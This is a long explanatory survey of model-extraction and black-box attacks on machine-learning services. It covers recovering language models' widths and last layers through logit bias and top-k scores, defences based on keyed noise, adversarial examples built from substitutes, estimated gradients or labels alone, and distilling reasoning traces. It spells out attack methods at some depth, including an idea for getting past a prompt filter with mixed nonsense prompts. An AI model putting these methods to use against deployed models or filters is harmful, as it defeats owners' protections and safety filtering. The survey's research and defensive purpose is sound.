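Size is a further obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three million times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network in the partly white-box experiment. Of the 2020 extractions in the table, the one that needed the fewest queries per parameter took about 30. At that rate, which is optimistic for a deep network, extracting a model of Kimi's size would take more than 80 trillion queries. At 50 cents per thousand, those would cost about $40 billion, hundreds of times the reported cost of training GPT-4. An attacker would do better to extract part of a language model, such as its final layer, or to train another model on its answers.

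Small models are more vulnerable. Secrecy gives practically no protection to a credit-scoring or fraud model that uses logistic regression and returns exact probabilities if customers can choose its inputs freely.

### Networks that could keep a secret

Better attacks will not overcome every obstacle, because some networks are impossible to learn from queries in any reasonable time. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and whose outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without it. An attacker can choose the inputs and still not predict the next output better than chance after any feasible number of queries. (Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes it.)

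A fairly small ReLU network can compute a pseudorandom function, because neurons can imitate the logic gates that ordinary computers use. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. The designer stores the function's key in the network's constants. An attacker might learn something by sending fractions such as 0.5, so the designer also adds neurons that force the output to zero unless every input is close to 0 or 1. An attack that could efficiently copy every ReLU network would copy this one too, and so break the pseudorandom function.

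This is consistent with the polynomial-time attacks, because they rely on assumptions about the target. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their attack could fail on a network built to resist it.

Another hardness result, proved by Blum and Rivest in 1993, is less relevant. They showed that deciding whether any three-neuron network fits a given list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in the worst case. Canales-Martínez and colleagues observe that this result applies to an attacker who has to work with a list someone else chose, whereas an extraction attacker chooses the queries.

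The pseudorandom network is also a poor guide to trained models. A network trained on a million examples of a pseudorandom function would do no better than chance on a new example. A model that does well on new photographs must have learned something that can be learned from examples, so an attacker with enough similar photographs and the model's answers could probably train a copy of comparable accuracy. Recovering the exact function is harder, because even if the copy agrees with the original on nearly every photograph, the original may contain neurons that no feasible series of queries would switch on or off.

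## What language model interfaces reveal about the model behind them

The attacks on small networks require precise control over the inputs, as well as outputs that bend abruptly as the inputs change. A large language model usually offers neither, but the last step of its calculation leaves a pattern in its answers that doesn't depend on such bends. In 2024, two groups of researchers used this pattern to work out facts that OpenAI had kept secret about its models, in one case for a dollar.

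### The shape of the last layer

Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses what it has computed about the text into one list of numbers, the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a table of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The length of the hidden vector, known as the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, Meta's LLaMA models of 2023 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Because these models compute 32,000 logits from at most 8,192 numbers, the logits can't all vary independently.

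Take a toy model with three words and a width of two. Its hidden vector is (a, b), and its last layer works like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \\ z_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The third logit is always the sum of the first two. An outsider who knows nothing about the model sends three prompts and gets back (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (4, 0, 4). The third response is 8/3 times the second minus 4/3 times the first, and every later response can also be built from those two. The number of responses needed to build all the others is called the rank. Here it is two, which is the model's width.

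A standard calculation called singular value decomposition can find such a pattern even in a table with 32,000 columns, where nobody could spot it by eye. It splits the responses into independent directions and gives each direction a singular value, which measures how much the responses vary along it. The three toy responses have singular values of 7.4, 2.2 and 0. On a real model, rounding errors make the last values tiny instead of zero, so an attacker looks for the point where the values suddenly drop.

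In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method to estimate the widths of six open models whose true widths were known. With Pythia-1.4B, the number of sizeable singular values rose with the number of prompts until it levelled off at 2,048, the model's true width. The estimates were right to within one for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. Closer inspection showed that it uses only 757 of its dimensions.

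Commercial interfaces return probabilities instead of logits, but this doesn't hide the pattern. Probabilities preserve the gaps between logits, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, proved that they are confined to an equally small space. (The toy model is too small to show this, since the gaps between three logits amount to two numbers whatever the width.)

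### Getting the full list from an interface that shows five

The harder problem was that no commercial interface showed a probability for every token. In early 2024 OpenAI's gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. But it also let customers encourage or ban up to 300 tokens by adding a number, called a logit bias, to each one's logit.

Together, the two features let a customer recover the rest of the list. A large bias lifts an unlikely token into the top five, where the customer can see its probability. The bias distorts that probability, but the customer knows the size of the bias, so they can compare the lifted token with the token that was already most likely, subtract the bias, and recover the original gap between their logits. A customer who lifted four tokens at a time could rebuild the whole list for one prompt in about 25,000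 queries.

Hiding the probabilities would not have kept the logits secret, because a customer could still raise the bias on a token until the model output it. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this method that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities were visible.

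The low rank also means that an attacker needs fewer queries after learning how the logits are related. In the toy model, someone who knows that the third logit is the sum of the first two never has to measure it again. Finlayson and colleagues calculated that for a model with a width of 4,096, an attacker who had mapped the space of possible outputs would need only about 800 queries for each further list of logits, since 4,096 logits determine the other 96,000.

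### What the attack found

OpenAI gave Carlini's team permission to attack five of its models and confirmed afterwards that every width was correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
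| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team recovered the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. On the project's web page, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, they wrote that most people, themselves included, had dismissed model extraction as impractical.

OpenAI asked one group of researchers not to publish the widths of two GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, published an estimate for another version of GPT-3.5. They collected nearly 6,000 full lists of next-token probabilities and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty responses can only make a model look wider than it is.

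This guess is less certain than the other team's results. It holds only if about 500 of the responses were faulty, and OpenAI did not always use powers of two for a model's width, as babbage-002 shows. A width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fit the measurement with no faulty responses.

An outsider who knows the width can roughly estimate the size of the whole model. *Inferring the model dimension of API protected LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the rule of thumb that a model has about 10nd² weights, where n is the number of layers and d is the width. At a width of 4,096, that is about 5 billion weights with 30 layers and 10 billion with 60. The attack doesn't reveal the number of layers, so the outsider has to assume a number typical for models of that width. The estimate can also be far too low for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

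### How much of the model this is

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total.

The attacker doesn't recover even those weights exactly. Suppose the toy model's hidden vector were (a + b, b) instead of (a, b), and its last layer had the rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every logit would come out the same, so an outsider can't tell which version the owner has. For example, the hidden vector (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), which gives 3 − 2 = 1, then 2, then 3, as before. In general, the attack recovers the layer multiplied by an unknown square table of numbers, with as many rows and columns as the width. Carlini and colleagues had to work out this table by comparing their copies of ada and babbage with the real weights before they could check the copies.

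An attacker can remove part of the ambiguity because most current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which restricts the possible logits to a curved surface. Fitting that surface rules out every version of the weights except those that differ from the true ones by a rotation. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, did this on a toy model with a width of 64, and the result matched the true weights to within rounding error once rotated into place. The attacker can never determine the rotation, because rotating every hidden vector and adjusting the last layer to compensate would leave every output unchanged.

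Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below, because its calculations are not linear. Khilar argues that the problem is more basic, since very different weights in that layer can produce identical outputs. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one table could change without affecting any output, because they act only on combinations of values that the model's inputs never produce.

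The 87.5% figure is weak evidence of how much of a commercial model is beyond recovery, because it comes from a model built so that its inputs varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. A thief also doesn't need weights that no input ever uses. The obstacle is reproducing what the lower layers do, and nobody has shown how to do that exactly for a large language model.

So the direct loss to OpenAI was small, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from someone learning this layer. But the attack showed that two convenient features, neither designed to reveal anything about the model's architecture, could expose information the company had deliberately withheld.

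### Closing the leak

Carlini's team warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the major models no longer accepted the queries the attack relied on.

The simplest fix is to remove the logit bias, but customers use it to control what a model writes. A list of banned words would preserve some of that control without helping an attacker. Carlini and colleagues also suggested misleading the attacker about the model's width. They added extra dimensions of faint random noise to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, which made its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768.

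Another option is to add noise to the logits. Boyle and colleagues tested several kinds on Mistral-7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, and found that most of the obvious ones fail:

- If the noise is the same for every prompt, it doesn't hide the rank.
- If it is fresh for every query, an attacker can repeat each prompt about 40 times and average it away.
- Multiplying each logit by a random amount badly damaged the model's answers, and the width was still visible.
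- Sorting the noise so that larger logits got larger amounts gave the width away by itself, since the order of the noise copied the order of the logits.

Their preferred method first stretches the logits without changing their order, then adds noise computed from the hidden vector and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so repeating a query and averaging the results doesn't remove it. The idea comes from watermarking, which uses a secret key to bias a model's word choices so that its owner can later recognise the text. The method also meets Kerckhoffs's requirement, since the owner can publish the method and replace the key.

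The protected model scored 56.55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 57.78% for the original. Adding noise without the stretching step lowered the score further, to between 44.75% and 55.28%. None of the attacks the team tried recovered the width.

The defence degrades the model's output more than the exam scores suggest. It keeps the most likely tokens in roughly the right order but changes their probabilities a great deal. On average, it moved about half the total probability from some tokens to others. A customer who only wants text might not notice, but the probabilities would be of little use for judging how confident the model is.

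Finlayson and colleagues thought companies might do better not to fix the leak. The space of possible outputs differs from model to model, so it can identify the model. In their test on Pythia-70M, an output fitted the space of the training snapshot that produced it, but not those of the snapshots just before and after. A customer could therefore check whether a company had quietly changed its model. If the outputs changed but the space stayed the same, the company had probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changed too, it had probably retrained the whole model.

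The same test could reveal that a company had passed off someone else's open model as its own, although a little extra training would disguise the model. When OpenAI and Google closed the leak, they also removed a check that outsiders could run without permission.

### Patterns across whole sequences

The last layer limits the predictions a model can make about the next token. Later research found a similar pattern in whole passages, but the last layer does not explain that pattern.

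Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built very large tables from open models. Each row stood for the beginning of a text and each group of columns for a possible continuation, and the entries were the logits for the token after the continuation. A fairly small number of rows was enough to approximate the rest, whereas each row would contain something new if every beginning affected the model in its own way.

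The singular values of these tables shrink steadily, with no sudden drop. The i-th is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, and α determines whether a short summary can describe a very large table. A summary that keeps r directions leaves out the sum of the squared singular values after the r-th. If α is above 1/2, that sum stays finite however large the table grows, so a fixed number of directions can reach any chosen accuracy, whereas if α is below 1/2, the number of directions has to grow with the table. α was about 0.536 for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B and about 0.374 for a smaller, untrained OLMo model, so the pattern comes from training and not just from the architecture.

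Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to continue a text without showing that text to the model while generating the continuation. They described the text as a weighted mix of other texts, sent only those other texts to the model, and combined the logits it returned. They generated five 15-token continuations for each of 50 passages. The results were closer to the model's real behaviour than those of an earlier snapshot from its training, even when the other texts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens.

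They suggest that someone could use this to get past a filter that blocks harmful prompts, since the filter would see only nonsense. However, they worked out the weights by querying the model on the target text, and a filter would have blocked those queries. They expect another model could supply the weights instead but did not test this.

In December 2025 the same three researchers, Golowich, Liu and Shetty, proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an algorithm can learn to imitate any model whose table is close enough to low rank. The time and the number of queries it needs grow only polynomially. The algorithm has to choose its own queries and see the logits, because even some models of rank two are probably impossible to learn efficiently from samples of their text alone.

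The theorem doesn't yet cover real models. It assumes that the error falls quickly as the summary gets longer, in proportion to 1/d^C, where d is the number of directions and C is a large number. Golowich and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.1 on OLMo2-1B. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many directions. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. With 4,000 directions, the copy produced sentences such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

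That is far from copying a commercial model, but the theorem is a reason not to assume that size alone makes a model impossible to copy from queries. The algorithm only imitates the model's behaviour, so the original weights would stay secret even if it worked.

### What an outsider can see today

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models show scores for the 20 most likely tokens. Companies that run open models with the program vLLM can show any number of scores. Without a logit bias, 20 scores per answer are far too few for the 2024 attack, which needs scores for more tokens than the model has hidden dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could rebuild the full list of scores from such an interface, although Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as the temperature,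 might leak it.

How much the missing scores protect depends on what kind of scores the interface shows. Suppose a model has ten words in its vocabulary and the interface shows only the top two logits, 3 and 1. Each of the eight hidden logits could be anything up to 1. The hidden words might therefore have almost no probability between them, or they might have as much as

$$\frac{8e^1}{e^3 + e^1 + 8e^1} \approx 49\%$$

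Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that this figure is also the greatest possible distance between two models that fit the visible scores. They measure distance by how much probability would have to move to turn one model's answer into the other's. If the interface instead shows the actual probabilities, 75% and 10%, the outsider knows that the hidden words share the remaining 15%, but not how it is split among them.

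The team applied this to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, after training it on school mathematics problems. The uncertainty averaged 91% with 20 raw logits visible and 81% with 100. With 20 probabilities visible instead, it was about 18%. OpenAI's interface returned such probabilities in 2024, and an owner whose interface still returns them should rely on the 18% figure.

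Nie and colleagues treat each prompt separately, so an attacker who combined answers from many prompts, perhaps by using the answers' low rank, might do better. Hiding a model's scores also does little to stop someone from copying its abilities. A second model trained on the first's written solutions gained 96% of the first's advantage in mathematics, while one trained on its top scores gained 12%.

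An interface that returns only text hides the unlikely tokens even better. A customer can ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers, but a token with a probability of one in a million will appear only about once in a million tries.

### What the scores say about the input

Scores can also carry information about the text or images a model was given. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple showed three open models pictures and asked for a one-word reply on whether a particular object was in them. They then trained simple classifiers to guess other facts about the picture from the logits for that word.

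The table shows how often the classifiers were right about the object in question, using logits from Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,400 computer-generated scenes, some with added blur or noise. The last column shows what a classifier could learn from the model's internal values.

| Property of the object | Chance | 20 logits visible | 500 to 600 logits | Internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 48% | 85% | 85% |
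| Shape | 33% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Material | 50% | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Size | 50% | 67% | 87% | 89% |

The classifiers could have made some of these guesses from the wording of the question, which always named the object's shape and sometimes its colour, material or size. But they also beat chance on properties that the question had not mentioned. They did much worse on other objects in the scene. With 20 logits visible, their guesses about those objects' colours, shapes, materials and sizes were at or only slightly above chance.

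An attacker would not need much data. Accuracy levelled off at about 5,000 queries, and even 100 gave results better than chance.

A model's scores can reveal its input, which matters when someone can see the scores but not the input. Most people who query a model supply the picture themselves, so they gain nothing from the leak. But a hospital might share a model's confidence scores with a contractor while keeping the scans private. The system prompt is another hidden input, and Finlayson and colleagues cite an earlier method that reconstructs hidden prompts from a model's full list of probabilities. An owner who shows scores therefore has to consider what the scores reveal about other people's data as well as about the model.

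### Time and traffic

An interface can also leak information through the timing and size of its responses. Carlini and colleagues assumed that their attacker learned nothing this way, but they cite research from 2020 in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. A remote customer has much less information. A larger model does more arithmetic for each token, so the speed at which text arrives hints at the model's size, but faster chips and other customers' requests also affect that speed. Traffic patterns threaten the user's privacy more than the secrecy of the weights. Encryption hides the words of an answer but not necessarily the size and timing of the packets that carry it. If a service sends each token as soon as it is ready, an eavesdropper may be able to estimate the length of every token and narrow down what the answer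 says. The service can make this harder by sending several tokens at once, which slows responses, or by padding every packet to the same size, which uses more data.

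## Whether an attacker can fool a model without seeing inside it

Copying a large network exactly could take trillions of queries, but an attacker who only wants a wrong answer doesn't need a copy. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who can only send test messages to an account behind a spam filter and see which ones get through. Earlier research had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek asked how many test messages the spammer needs to find a version of an advertisement that gets through with as few changed words as possible.

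One attack works against linear filters, which add up a weight for each word and block a message if the total is too high. The spammer starts with an ordinary email that the filter accepts, and treats it as the advertisement with many changes. The spammer undoes these changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that doesn't get the message blocked, and then tries to replace pairs of the remaining changes with a single new one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. If a message with less than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the total more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined, so the spammer would already have found that swap.

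The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of words. But Lowd and Meek also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict. So the spammer can find a nearly ideal message without being able to work out everything the filter does.

They tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Successful runs typically changed 10 to 34 words, and more than half came within 17% of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the spammer tried. Trying only the 1,000 most common words, instead of 23,000, cut the queries against one filter from 261,000 to 25,000 but raised the number of changed words from 23 to 34. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer couldn't start because no single change they tried altered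 the verdict.

Neural networks are not linear, so attackers need other methods. Attackers who can only query the target model have three: practise on a substitute model, estimate the gradient from the target's scores, or follow the border between two labels.

### Practising on a substitute

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adversarial examples built to fool one network sometimes fool another. They split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves, then trained two networks of different designs on the first half and a third network on the second. They then altered test pictures until the first network got every one wrong.

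The network with a different design got 26.2% of the altered pictures wrong, and the one trained on the other half got 5.9% wrong. Both normally got about 2% wrong, and random noise of the same size barely raised that. When Szegedy and colleagues increased the average alteration from 0.062 to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. An attacker who doesn't have the target model can partly compensate by altering the pictures more, but people are more likely to notice larger changes.

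Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, even from different data. The weights don't have to match closely. Suppose an attacker trains a substitute for the toy network in which car's lead over truck is 12x₁ − 17x₂ instead of 13x₁ − 19x₂. The weights differ but have the same signs, so the fast gradient sign method lowers the first pixel and raises the second in both cases. Shifting each pixel by 0.02 changes the picture from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.58, 0.42). Car's lead falls from 0.4 to −0.18 in the substitute and from 0.2 to −0.44 in the hidden network, so both now classify the picture as a truck.

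An attacker who trains a substitute on unrelated data relies partly on luck, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) improved the odds by training the substitute on the target's labels. They had the target label 100 to 150 pictures of digits and trained a substitute on the results. They then made a copy of each picture, shifted slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, had the target label the copies, and trained again. Each round doubled the collection, so 100 pictures became 6,400 after six rounds. Substitutes trained on the target's labels for random noise had learned nothing useful.

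Researchers attacked classifiers hosted by three companies. MetaMind's misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, even though the substitute model used to alter them read only 81% of ordinary digits correctly. With 800 queries to each, the researchers got Amazon's classifier to misclassify 96.19% of altered inputs and Google's 88.94%. At Google's 2016 price, 800 queries cost 40 cents. The attacker didn't need to know what kind of model the target was. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that inputs altered to fool one kind of model, such as a neural network, can also fool another, such as a decision tree.

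The three classifiers were fairly easy targets. Papernot and colleagues had created them by uploading a standard set of digits to each service, although they never saw the resulting weights. They also changed pixel values by 0.3, a large amount, though they judged that people could still read the digits.

Adversarial examples built on one model are less likely to fool another when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an attack on the image-labelling company Clarifai in which only 18% of the examples aimed at a particular label worked.

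### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can measure its gradient with small nudges, as in the toy network, and use it to work out how far to move. Suppose a hidden model looks at one brightness value, x, and returns the probability of "car" using a formula the attacker can't see:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4x - 2)}}$$

At x = 0.6 the model returns 59.9%. The attacker sends two more queries, one on each side, and divides the difference in probability by the distance between them:

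$$\frac{p(0.61) - p(0.59)}{0.02} = \frac{0.60826 - 0.58904}{0.02} \approx 0.961$$

The true slope is also 0.961. To change the label, the attacker has to lower the probability by about 0.099, which at this slope means lowering x by about 0.103. The attacker tries 0.497, and the model returns a probability of 49.7%.

Measuring pixel values one at a time is too slow for a photograph. In *ZOO*, Chen (2017) reduced the work by changing one part of the picture at a time, focusing on the values most likely to matter, and searching for a smaller pattern of changes that could be enlarged to fit the picture.

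Ilyas and colleagues changed all the values at once. They added a faint pattern of random noise to the picture, then subtracted the same pattern from the original, and compared the probabilities of the label they wanted. If the probability was higher with the pattern added, the pattern pointed partly in a useful direction. They weighted each pattern by the difference it made and averaged a few dozen of them:

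$$\nabla p(x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(x+\sigma u_i) - p(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here uᵢ is a noise pattern, n is the number of patterns and σ sets their strength. The estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs a direction that helps and can measure again after each step.

### Following the border with labels alone

When a service returns only labels, an attacker can't measure how small changes to an input shift the model's scores. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) got around this in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack starts with a large change that already produces a wrong label, then makes the change smaller while keeping the label wrong. They tried it on two Clarifai models.

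In the toy network, an attacker who wants the picture (0.6, 0.4) to get the label "truck" could start from (0.6, 0.9), which already gets it. The attacker repeatedly halves the gap between the two pictures, checking the label each time, and finds the border at about (0.6, 0.4105), where the second pixel has changed by 0.0105. The attacker then tries small sideways steps along the border, keeping those that bring the picture closer to the original. The best point is (0.59375, 0.40625), where neither pixel has changed by more than 0.00625. An auditor with the weights could calculate this limit directly.

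Ilyas and colleagues found another way to use labels. They added random noise to a picture many times and counted how often it kept the label they wanted. That fraction replaces the missing probability, but each estimate takes dozens of queries.

They compared all three kinds of output on the same ImageNet classifier. Each attack tried to make the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label and could change each colour value by at most 0.05. The last column below gives the cost at Clarifai's price at the time, $2.40 per thousand queries.

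| What the service returns | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label's probability | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

Hiding the probabilities therefore made the attack more than 200 times as expensive. At ten queries a second, it also lengthened the attack from about 20 minutes to three days. Few people would spend $6,480 to make a model mislabel one photograph, but a fraudster might if a single success paid enough.

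Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only some labels and didn't publish a full list of them. They gradually turned a photograph of a dog into a photograph of skiers while keeping the label "dog". The finished picture looked like skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The attack needed changes of up to 0.1, twice the limit in the other experiments.

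### From millions of queries to twenty

Attackers now need far fewer queries when any wrong label will do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe a label-only attack that moves every colour value up or down by the same amount, so it only has to find the right sign for each. They prove that, given enough queries, this kind of search approaches the result of the fast gradient sign method. The attack can stop well before that, because earlier researchers found that getting the signs right for the most important 20–30% of values was enough to fool classifiers more than 70% of the time.

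Most earlier attacks started from random noise or another arbitrary pattern. Liu and colleagues start from a blotchy pattern based on the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail, which they can make without querying the model. They then flip whole blotches at a time, since neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. The table shows how often their attack and three others fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier with changes of up to 0.05.

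| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

All four attacks had the same target and goal, so the gains come from better methods. These gains also show how quickly the protection gained by hiding scores can shrink. An owner who judged a label-only service safe because HopSkipJump usually failed would have underestimated the later attacks.

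The new attack did as well on commercial image-labelling services. With changes of up to 0.05, it succeeded on all the test images sent to Google and Imagga, 90% of those sent to Baidu and 75% of those sent to Tencent. ADBA succeeded on between 33% and 83% of images at the same limit. When the new attack succeeded, it took about 20 queries on average, which would cost a few cents at Clarifai's old price.

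Any wrong label counted as a success, so these figures don't mean that attackers can make Google's service return any label they choose for a few cents. Some of the errors may also have been minor, because a service with thousands of labels has many near-synonyms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for a chosen label is harder, and they suggest it as future work.

Attackers can also combine the methods. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) uses substitute models to better estimate the gradient that a label-only attack follows. People have also got past the safeguards on closed language models with only an ordinary customer's access.

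### Hidden models that also have a defence

Secrecy makes much more difference when the owner has also trained the model to resist adversarial examples. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested popular black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255 of its range. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled an undefended network 87% of the time but a network with a defence from 2020 only 2% of the time.

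The next table compares attackers with different levels of access to three defended models. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had ordinary adversarial training. Swin-L, a much larger model, also had more varied training data and was the hardest for an attacker with full access to fool.

| What the attacker uses | Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | AutoAttack | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |
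| Scores | Square | 20.6% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| Labels | SignFlip | 4.6% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| An undefended substitute | LGV | 2.3% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

On Swin-L, an attacker with the model's weights succeeded three times as often as one who saw only its output scores, and about 25 times as often as one who worked from an undefended substitute model. Doubling the queries didn't close the gap for two attacks that combine substitutes with queries. It made little difference to one and raised the other's success on a defended model from 33% to 38%, even with a much larger permitted change to the input.

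The attacks on Swin-L improved more when Djilani and colleagues repeated them with substitutes that were themselves defended. The success rate of GHOST, a transfer attack, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. That of BASES, which adjusts a group of substitutes using the target's answers, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, nearly half the rate with full access. Some of the protection in the table therefore came from attackers using undefended substitutes, and anyone can download defended ones. The BASES result probably overstates what an attacker could usually achieve, because one of its substitutes was a smaller relative of Swin-L that the same researchers had trained with the same defence.

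Defended substitutes did worse on undefended targets, lowering success by 35 points on average. This agrees with what Fenaux and colleagues found.

A classifier that combines a defended network with an ordinary one can be vulnerable to an attacker who can't see inside it. Djilani and colleagues tested one such classifier, which ranked second of their nine against AutoAttack. But several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled models with only basic adversarial training, probably because the attackers' substitute models resembled its ordinary half.

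How safe a defended model looks also depends on how much the attacker may change an input. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training with shifts of 0.3 cut the success rate of their substitute attack to 1.3% when the attacker also used shifts of 0.3. The rate rose to 10.3% when the attacker used shifts of 0.4. A model trained with shifts of 0.15 misclassified 38.5% of examples shifted by 0.3.

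This may partly explain why the attack from Liu and colleagues looks so much stronger than SignFlip. It fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model about half the time within 1,000 queries, but most of their tests allowed changes about three times as large as those Djilani and colleagues allowed. The comparison on the undefended model showed that the newer method is also better, so the 1.7% that SignFlip managed on Swin-L is not a safe estimate of what a label-only attacker can do now. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose defences that stronger attacks later get past. AutoAttack's 26% shows that at least a quarter of the pictures have a small change that fools Swin-L, whether or not today's query-only attacks can find it.

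## Whether access controls can stop a model from being copied

A company that wants a language model as good as a rival's can distil the rival's model by asking it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the company needs only the answers, which the owner sells. Owners therefore rely on access controls, which limit who may query the model, how often, and what the answers contain.

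### How one model learns from another

In the terms of the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, a large "teacher" model supplies the outputs and a smaller "student" trains on them. At each point in the teacher's text, the student gives a probability to the token that the teacher wrote next, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. If x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reply, training reduces the sum

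$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{student}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The teacher's weights don't appear in this formula. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights, and nobody could work out the teacher's weights by inspecting the student.

The formula also helps explain why a student model learns more from reasoning traces than from answers alone. If it is trained only on the answer to 17 × 24, raising the probability of "408" does little to help it with 18 × 23. When the training text also includes the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, the sum has a term for every token of every step, and the same kinds of step recur in other problems.

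*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which another team put 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. A small open model trained on the answers alone scored 68.4% on a set of mathematics problems. The team never saw GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning, so they used a separate model to guess it from the answers and summaries. Adding the guessed reasoning to the training text raised the score to 76.0%.

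Anthropic found a similar gap using real traces from Claude Opus 4.8. A Chinese-language news report, 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the traces cost the student 8.6 points, but the summaries still produced a capable programmer. (The report doesn't give the student's score before training, so it isn't clear how much either kind of text taught it.)

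### What Anthropic and the US government allege

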